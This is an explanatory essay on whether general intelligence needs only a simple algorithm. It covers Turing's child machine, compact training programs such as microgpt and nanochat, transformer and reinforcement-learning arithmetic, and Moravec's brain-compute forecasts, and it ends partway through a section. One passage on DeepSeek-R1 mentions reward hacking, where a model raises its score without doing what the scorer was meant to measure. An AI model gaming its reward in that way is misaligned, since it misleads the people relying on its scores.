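# Early claims that general intelligence needs only a simple algorithm, and how they turned out

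## The claim and how it can be scored

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across most of the tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. From the 1980s to the 2000s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed about what a machine would need to have it. Some argued that a simple learning method would be enough once computers were fast enough. Others thought a mind needed many different mechanisms, or a vast store of hand-entered knowledge, or insights that nobody had yet had. Today's leading AI systems come from a learning method and a very large amount of computing, so we can now judge who was right, and about what.

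### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) arrived at the idea before the dispute began, while estimating the work needed to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that such a program would need at most about a billion (10⁹) binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years (60 workers × 50 years × roughly 330 days × 1,000 digits), "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He described an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was the small part, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

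Turing did not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then alter it. This resembles evolution, except that the experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Some of the teaching would use rewards, which make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishments, which make it less likely to. Turing saw that the machine could not receive more information this way than the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted to teach it through language as well. He left open whether the machine should start out as simple as possible or with a complete system of logical inference built in.

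Most of the field did not take up the child machine for about three decades. As François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recounts, AI textbooks often left learning out altogether until the mid-1980s. Between then and the 2000s a newcomer would have met at least these camps:

- Symbolic AI, for a long time the dominant one, treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by logical rules.
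- Builders of expert systems and knowledge bases thought that machines mainly lacked knowledge, which people would have to write down for them.
- Marvin Minsky and those who followed him held that intelligence comes from a great many different mechanisms working together.
- Connectionists worked on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change with experience.
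- Researchers in statistical machine learning built models that predict from data, usually for one task at a time, and mostly kept away from talk of general intelligence.
- A few theorists, among them Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter, derived an ideal learner from the mathematics of prediction.
- Hardware forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and expected intelligence to follow once the machines caught up.
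- Sceptics of all these programmes thought that the decisive ideas were still missing.

The camps overlapped. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was one of the few early advocates of generality, but by Chollet's account he expected it to come from better knowledge bases.

### Three claims in one

People who said that intelligence needs only a simple algorithm were often making three claims at once. The method claim is that a simple training method for general intelligence exists. A training method is the procedure, written by people, that adjusts a system using data or experience. The scale claim is that such a method is already roughly known and mainly lacks scale, meaning training compute (the total number of operations used in training), data, and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The date claim is that general intelligence will arrive by a given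 year.

The claims about method, scale and date each need their own evidence. Someone can accept the method claim and still think the method is a century away. The best support for the scale claim comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements of how a model's error falls as scale grows. Predicting a date requires evidence for both of these claims, plus a forecast of computing power, the number of basic operations a machine performs per second (older writers counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second). It also requires a guess about algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same result with less compute.

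Turing, for example, was right about one of these and wrong about the others. He was right about method, since the machines that now hold conversations learned to do it. But he was wrong about scale. He thought it "probably not necessary" to make computers any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At a generous thousand operations a second, a 1950 computer would have needed about a million times the age of the universe to finish it. Turing also assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, but language models read vastly more than any child does.

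Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, computers with a storage of about 10⁹ bits would play the "imitation game" so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. An ordinary home computer had roughly that much memory by 2000, but machines could not yet converse that well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. With instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was taken for the human 73% of the time, so the interrogators were right in only 27% of cases. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, was taken for the human 56% of the time. Its 405 billion parameters, at the usual 16 bits each, need several thousand times the storage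 Turing allowed for, although a smaller model might well be enough.

The forecast came true no later than March 2025, about twenty-five years late. Its 30% target was also easier to reach than it sounds. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen included as a baseline, fooled people 23% of the time.

### Methods, models, and the cost of running them

A training method produces a trained model, which is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that nobody wrote by hand. In a neural network, the parameters are the strengths of the connections. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The training method may fit in a small file while the model takes up far more storage, so showing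 that one is simple does not show that the other is.

Turing used this distinction to resolve a paradox. A machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it seems that learning could not change them. He answered that the rules governing the learning stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

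Training a model sets its parameters, while running it, which engineers call inference, uses those parameters to produce an answer. The two make separate demands on hardware, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing large developers devote to research, to training and to inference. The distinction matters for old forecasts based on the brain, because an estimate of how many operations a brain performs each second helps estimate the computing needed to run a mind but not the computing needed to produce one.

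How people run a model can also change what it does. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports the model's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. With the effort setting at "high", Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In a setup that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. A count of the lines in a training program would not include whatever caused that difference.

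### What "simple" can mean

The most concrete meaning of "simple" is short code. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen set the limit at a thousand lines of Python or some other language. He did not believe anyone would ever find such a program, but he thought researchers should work as if they might.

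Requiring only a few ideas is different from requiring only a short program. A short program can depend on a dozen discoveries that took decades to make, while a long one can be mostly routine code supporting a single idea. Michael Nielsen's Neural Networks and Deep Learning offers Newton's theory of gravitation as the model case of few ideas, because one principle accounts for planets, comets, tides and cannonballs. Nielsen expected intelligence to need many powerful ideas. He liked what the mathematician Jack Schwartz told a quarrelling panel in the 1980s, that some of the developments under discussion might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

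A learner can also be simple in having little built-in structure, meaning few assumptions or mechanisms designed into it before it sees any data. The blank notebook stands for this kind of simplicity. Chollet describes two old views of the mind, as a collection of special-purpose programs and as a blank slate that can learn anything, and thinks both are probably wrong. He also warns that engineers can give a system almost any level of skill if they have unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data. This matters when comparing learners, because one with very little built in may have relied on more data instead.

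Finally, "simple" may mean easy to understand, and this is where the learning method and the model it produces differ most. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. He had also shown how little code it takes to baffle people, with a program that used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer. It answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from its earlier ones. In an article by Erika Johnson, Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at UC San Diego, similarly says that language models work very well but "we do not understand why we were successful."

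### Giving credit

How much credit a claim deserves depends on both whether it came true and how likely each side would have thought that was beforehand. Suppose the holders of one view would have given an event a 60 per cent chance and their opponents would have given it 10 per cent. If the event happens, it favours the first view by six to one. If both sides would have said 60 per cent, it favours neither. Hardly anyone in the 1980s recorded probabilities, so in practice the ratio is a rough judgement based on what people wrote.

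The claims vary in whether they were specific enough to be proved wrong. Turing's forecast was, because it gave a year, a storage capacity, a percentage and a time limit of five minutes. No event could have refuted Schwartz's remark about a hundred Nobel prizes. Many forecasts fall in between. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Minsky's statement in the 1960s that the problems of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That sets a rough deadline, but "substantially" is vague enough to make the forecast hard to score.

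A claim's reasons have to be right as well as its outcome, because only good reasons justify trusting the same person, or the same kind of argument, next time. One current example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for years for AI that uses explicit symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of the organisation's puzzle games as logical rules in its own shorthand, and Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating". If he argued that intelligent systems will use symbols, he has a point. If he argued that engineers must design the symbols in, the result helps him only if OpenAI's engineers did so, and he himself complains that little is known about how the system works.

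### Why the scores are partial

The claim is harder to score because people disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that it has. Their standard, as Johnson summarises it, requires breadth across many fields and real depth within them, but not perfection, a body or a humanlike way of working. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance, and revolutionary discovery. They judge that the best language models had met the first two by early 2026, and note that few humans ever meet the third. In September OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, relayed in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model produced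 the proof and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof had not yet been independently scrutinised.

Others use a stricter or different standard. ARC Prize asks for the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels, which is strong evidence of efficiency in small abstract worlds but weaker evidence that it can acquire any skill. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates general intelligence to the first large language models, even though they were barely articulate. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long warned against overconfidence in the field, still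 says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not think or reason as people do. AI could still be general in that case, if one accepts that there is more than one way to be intelligent.

Test scores do not settle the matter, and AGI Society states that no generally accepted test exists. Its list of scores for Astra runs from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, down to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Disputes over definitions affect claims about dates the most. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, which was either impressively accurate or somewhat too early, depending on the definition. Claims of impossibility are affected least. For example, the claim that no single trained network could both chat fluently and solve research-level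 mathematics has already proved wrong on every definition. The claim that one simple method would suffice for all of general intelligence has not yet been confirmed on the stricter definitions.

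## How simple the method behind today's AI is

Developers build a language model in two main phases. They first train it to predict text, then have it practise tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. The smallest complete program for the first phase is *microgpt* (2026), 200 lines of Python code by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI. He wrote it to strip the method to its essentials. The program trains on 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "karia" and "vialan". Its small size makes it a good guide to how the large systems learn.

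### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which in large systems are common words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 100,000. In microgpt they are single letters, plus a marker for the beginning or end of a name, for a total of 27. The model trains on five predictions from the name "emma": "e" from the opening marker, "m" from "e", "m" from "em", "a" from "emm", and the closing marker from "emma". Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is always the next token in the text.

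For each exercise, the model produces 27 scores, one per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The loss, which measures the error, is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 1/2, and 4.6 if it was 1/100.

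An untrained microgpt assigns equal probability to each of the 27 tokens, which gives a loss of about 3.3. Training on a thousand names lowers the loss to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among about eleven equally likely tokens.

### One training step

Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing each parameter a little. The gradient of a parameter is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises, so the rule is:

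new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Take a toy model with only three possible next tokens, whose parameters are simply the three scores. All three start at 0, and the right answer is "a". For a softmax with this loss, the gradient of each score equals the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the right one. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step does this:

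| Next token | Score before | Probability before | Gradient | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (correct) | 0 | 0.333 | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.452 |
| m | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.274 |
| end of name | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.274 |

The loss falls from 1.10 to 0.79. Training a large model repeats this step with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens.

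In a real network, the parameters affect the scores through long chains of additions and multiplications. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in a single pass, working backwards from the loss and multiplying the rates of change along each chain. Karpathy gives the example L = a × b + a, where a = 2 and b = 3, so L = 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, because a affects L both through the product, at a rate of 3, and on its own, at a rate of 1. The gradient of a is therefore 4, and the gradient of b is 2. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves a to 1.6 and b to 2.8, which lowers L to 6.08. His program also uses a refinement called Adam, which steadies the direction of the steps and adjusts their size using running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares.

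### Inside the transformer

The network that turns earlier tokens into scores is nearly always a form of transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and another for the token's position, and adding the two. Each vector has 16 numbers in microgpt, 512 in the original transformer's standard version and more than 10,000 in the largest models. The numbers in the token vectors are parameters, so training sets them too.

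The next part, attention, lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The program multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with every available key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. After dividing by the square root of the vectors' length, it applies softmax to get weights and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

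Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the input so far is "emm" and the scaled matches for "e", "m" and "m" are 2, 0 and 0. The weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of what attention passes on comes from the "e". A transformer does this several times in parallel with different tables so that it can pick up different relations. The square root is there because long vectors tend to produce large matches, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would push softmax into a region where the gradients almost vanish.

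Attention is the only place where information passes between tokens. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It expands the vector, sets negative numbers to zero and shrinks the result back to the original length. Almost half of microgpt's 4,192 parameters are in this network. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to their input, which lets gradients travel back through many layers. A rescaling step keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking out of control. Large models stack a hundred or more of these layers. One more table turns the final vector into scores.

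Most earlier networks for text had to process one token after another. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel. The larger of the two original models trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and set a single-model record in English-to-French translation, using a small fraction of the computation needed to train its best competitors. The transformer's advantage therefore came partly from how well it suited the hardware. Little about language is built into it beyond the order of the tokens. For example, microgpt can train on city names or short poems instead of its original list of names with no other change to the code.

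### Rewarding answers that check out

A model trained only to predict text will continue a mathematics problem as such texts usually continue, which may not be correct. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model produces its own attempts, a procedure scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. In mathematics, the procedure can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming it can run the code against tests. Turing's rewards and punishments were a version of the same idea.

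In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experiment with little else in it. The company took a model that had already learned to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote sixteen answers to each problem. A rule gave a reward for a correct result and another for setting out the answer in the required format, and nothing judged the reasoning in between. The training method, group relative policy optimization, scores each answer against the other fifteen:

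advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the sixteen answers are correct, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Two extra terms limit how far one update can go and how far the model can drift from a reference copy. When all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

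The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such updates. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average competitor's score. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it worked examples during this phase. But it had already learned from a vast amount of text, so the experiment does not show that rewards alone can produce reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now often use rewards of this kind.

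### What the leading systems have done

By September 2026, problems for secondary-school students no longer challenged AI much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath, and another OpenAI model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents (models that write, run and correct programs largely on their own) "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited better models, which could now keep working through long tasks.

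OpenAI has not published Astra's training code, so the evidence that the best systems use a simple method comes partly from open models whose makers describe how they trained them. One of these, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) by the chip company NVIDIA, matched the accuracy of the best publicly available language models. NVIDIA trained it to predict the next token on 20 trillion tokens, then put it through several more rounds of training, including reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

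### A thousand lines

In 2015, Michael Nielsen doubted that anyone would write artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he counts a computer as intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human thinking ability. Besides microgpt, Karpathy has published two compact programs that help test Nielsen's doubt: *nanoGPT* (2022), which trains models to predict text, and *nanochat* (2025), which covers every stage from raw text to a chatbot on a web page.

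| Program | Lines of code | What it trains | Time and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | a model with 4,192 parameters that invents names | about a minute on a laptop |
| nanoGPT | about 600 | a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | about four days on eight GPUs |
| nanochat | 8,304 | a small chatbot | about four hours on eight GPUs, for $100 |

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, wrote fluent paragraphs that soon lost coherence. nanochat's $100 chatbot can hold a conversation of sorts, which Karpathy compares to talking to a kindergartener. It scored 31.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would earn 25%. Reinforcement learning raised its score on primary-school arithmetic problems from 4.6% to 7.6%. Karpathy says that even an $800 version falls dramatically short of models like GPT-5.

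These programs are shorter than Nielsen's limit or within a factor of ten of it, but they fall far short of his standard of ability. Whether they support the claim that the method is simple depends on whether better results would take more code or only more scale. In the 2026 version of *nanochat*, the user makes a larger model by changing only the number of layers, and the program works out the other settings. OpenAI had already scaled up in much the same way, at great expense. Its 2020 model, GPT-3, was 117 times larger than GPT-2. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that GPT-3 used an architecture from early 2018, yet could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

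Reinforcement learning need not add much code either. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA program for training agents this way. The file that calculates advantages has 237 lines and the file for the loss has 393, even though each includes several alternative methods. A bare version of both phases would therefore probably fit into a thousand lines. Nobody has trained a leading system with such a program, because it would be too slow.

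Karpathy writes that everything microgpt leaves out "is just efficiency", but efficiency matters a great deal here. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training microgpt on a thousand names of about six letters each therefore takes some 180 million operations. It runs in about a minute, which is around 3 million operations a second. nanochat's $100 run needs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take about 400,000 years at microgpt's speed.

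### Kilobytes of code, terabytes of parameters

The *nanochat* code has 333,989 characters, or about 330 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. GLM-5, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters. Willison recorded its size at release as 1.51 terabytes, about 4.5 million times the size of the *nanochat* code. Engineers often save memory by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, but even then GLM-5 would be about a million times the size of the code.

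The gap comes from scale. At 16 bits each, microgpt's parameters fill about 8 kilobytes, roughly as much as the program itself. A larger model needs far more parameters but hardly any more code. Hu and colleagues give settings for training models with 4 billion and 753 billion parameters, and both runs use the same program, agent and learning algorithm. The larger run mainly needs more GPUs and different instructions for dividing the work among them.

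Almost everything in the larger file comes from the training data. The 20 trillion tokens used to train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* would fill about 90 terabytes at four or five characters each, while its 550 billion parameters take up 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits each. In principle, anyone with the same code, data and random starting values could repeat the calculation and get the same parameters, so the finished model contains nothing beyond what was in those three. The code is tiny, but a complete recipe for the model also has to include the data, most of which people wrote.

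Whether Nielsen was right to doubt that a thousand-line program could implement intelligence therefore depends on which program is meant. A thousand lines now looks like enough for the core of the program that does the learning, so he was probably too pessimistic about that one. The program that does the thinking includes the parameters, which make it far longer, so there he was right. He also doubted that anyone would find an easily described neural network that could implement intelligence. A transformer is easy to describe before training, but nobody can yet give a short description of a trained one.

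### What the short programs leave out

If the claim that the method is simple means that a short program is all there is, it leaves out most of the work done at a modern AI company. Karpathy himself lists many differences between microgpt and a commercial system, though in his view none of them alters the core algorithm.

Teams delete duplicates from their training text, filter it for quality and choose how much to take from each field. These choices can matter more than clever programming. The *nanochat* project records the fastest training runs that reach GPT-2's level. Between late January and early February 2026, improvements to the program cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76. In March a different dataset cut it to 2.02. A count of nanochat's lines of code doesn't reflect the skill that went into preparing that dataset.

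Splitting the work across many machines adds much more code. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, far more than any one GPU can hold, so engineers have to split both the model and the calculations. Hu and colleagues counted the lines in four open programs for reinforcement learning, excluding outside libraries. OpenRLHF has about 7,200, their own Molt 9,200, slime 25,000 and verl 62,000. Much of the difference is avoidable. Molt ran at 92% of slime's speed with about a third of the code, and verl is long partly because it supports several alternative systems for training and for generating text. Even Molt's count understates the code involved, because libraries handle the hardest parts of distributing the work. But nearly all of this code exists to do the same arithmetic faster, so it is evidence against the claim that the whole system is simple, but little evidence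 against the claim that the learning method is simple.

Tuning is a better objection, because its results add almost nothing to a program's length. A learning rate is one number on one line, however many experiments it took to find. Karpathy notes that a wrong setting at full scale can waste millions of dollars of computing, so teams first run many smaller trials. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the example of a limit on how far one update can move the model. Setting it too low made training ignore the gradients from many tokens and the model do worse, while setting it too high could make training unstable. A finished program contains only the values that worked, so its length understates how much people had to discover, including the many improvements in technique since the 1980s.

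The model from DeepSeek's reasoning experiment was also awkward to use, because it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was weak at tasks such as writing. For the released version, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, another round of training on selected answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning. For that last round, it trained further models to score helpfulness and safety, using 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 labelled examples. It used the preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the scorer was meant to measure. Most of these additions apply more prediction and reward to different data, so they don't add much to the theory, but they show that the bare method did not produce a finished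 product.

Task environments are the hardest part to classify. An environment is an artificial setting in which a model can practise, such as a simulated shop or a software project, with tools to use and a way to score the result. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 560 billion parameters in more than 10,000 environments from over 20 domains. If each new skill needs its own environment, developers are supplying by hand much of what the learner was supposed to work out for itself, as the builders of knowledge bases did. If practice in some environments carries over to unfamiliar ones, they are more like lessons, which Turing counted separately from the child program. The LongCat team reports strong generalisation to complex uses of tools, which favours the second view. It also credits that result to careful work on the environments and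 tasks, so much of the difficulty may have moved from designing the learner to preparing its education.

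## Estimating the computing power of a brain

Even a short training program needs a fast computer, so anyone who thought a simple method would be enough had to say how fast. The brain was the obvious basis for an estimate. The best-known estimate came from Hans Moravec, who had worked since the 1970s on robots that steer by camera.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Moravec knew from robotics that a program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so:

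1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, then:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Moravec extended the trend in the price of computing and concluded that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

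Moravec's figure is for a program that does the brain's job efficiently, and is far too low for simulating every cell. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one only 1,000 instructions a second, but a real neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. The weakest step in the estimate is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that the retina is typical of the brain. Moravec called this step a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

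Moravec checked his estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The computing needed for excellent chess also depends heavily on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

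### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec estimated that half a century of work had barely brought computers to the level of insects. Many experienced AI researchers expected human-level machines to take a few centuries more, but he thought they had misread the history. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS.

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) explains that the computers used in AI laboratories stayed at about the same speed from the 1960s to the late 1980s because budgets per machine shrank as quickly as computing got cheaper. The laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s, million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Another reason was the belief, taught by Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, that existing computers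 were fast enough.

Slow machines made it hard to find out what worked. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) described a vehicle-steering program that needed several minutes for each camera image. Testing a change could take hours, and Moravec could not reasonably try ideas that would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive on highways. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

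In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one any AI researcher had. If it depended on the typical computer, a funding agency could speed up progress by firing nearly all the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec needed to show that this had also stayed near 1 MIPS, although some laboratories had Connection Machines, which contained thousands of processors. Hanson also suspected a selection effect in Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing, and had instead picked problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster hardware might not help solve.

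Moravec replied that the Connection Machine was fast mainly in theory. His robot program had never run at more than about 40 MIPS on one, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. On the idea of firing people, he said that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political backlash to cut funding by 90%. In his example, if 1,000 researchers would reach human-level AI in year 20, then 125 researchers with eight times the computing each might reach it in year 17, and ten researchers in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, because so many depend on trial and error and on luck. Hanson pointed out that the example still lacked a formula for how discoveries depend on both people and machines.

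Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, and claimed only that computing power was the limit "under current circumstances". He never directly answered Hanson's question about whether faster hardware would help a machine acquire knowledge. Faster hardware did help, because language models acquire knowledge by training on text, which takes a huge amount of computing, though people had to write the text first. Hanson's reductio has also partly come true, since the leading AI systems now come from a few companies that own enormous computers.

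### The estimate goes up

Moravec had been revising his figure since the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts most of the changes.

| Written | Operations a second for a brain | Method | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | about 10¹² | switching events in brains and in circuits | in about ten years, with a crash programme costing a few billion dollars |
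| 1976–78 | about 10¹² | vision programs, and a count of the states neurons can reach | in about ten years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | the retina, scaled up by number of neurons | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | the retina, scaled up by volume | before 2030 for $1,000 |

The last change came from treating brain volume as a better guide than the number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, disputed this in the 1998 commentary. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate was too low, but a smaller multiplier would make it too high. His second argument gave better support for his conclusion. He counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, allowed one instruction for each, and got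 10¹⁶ instructions a second. Moravec answered that counting signals measures the brain's effort rather than what it achieves, since brains may need many signals to do a simple job.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also counted signals. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that in 2001 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023.

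If computers double in speed every year, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s, the difference between estimates of 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁶ changes the date by only about fourteen years.

### What $1,000 buys

The RTX 5080, a graphics card that NVIDIA launched in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs about 56 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. It performs over 100 trillion, Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, on the 16-bit numbers common in neural networks. The card also needs a computer, but $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today, which is roughly enough to buy both. His hardware forecast therefore came true about five years before his deadline. The actual doubling time was closer to eighteen months than twelve.

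Moravec's forecast came true, but in a different kind of chip from the one he had in mind. The main processor in a good desktop computer runs at a few hundred thousand MIPS, hundreds of times less than he forecast. In the 1998 commentary, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, asked why the cheap machine had to be general-purpose and suggested adding inexpensive specialised chips. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example but thought its advantage "may be fleeting". The advantage has lasted, and AI now runs largely on descendants of that hardware.

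Moravec's forecast for memory failed. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes. Combined with his estimate of speed, this came to one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio he observed in computers throughout their history. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about 1/6,000 of his estimate. GLM-5, the open model from early 2026, would need about 95 such cards just to hold its parameters at 16 bits each. A $1,000 machine can therefore do as many operations a second as Moravec estimated for the brain but lack the memory to run a leading model.

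Kurzweil's prediction was further off. The 2025 card falls short of his figure for 2023 by a factor of nearly 200 with 16-bit numbers, and by a factor of about 20 even with less precise 4-bit numbers.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI by 2010?

Later writers often say that Moravec predicted strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a series of invented conversations, and in the first, a Moravec of 1988 says that his book projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) repeats the claim.

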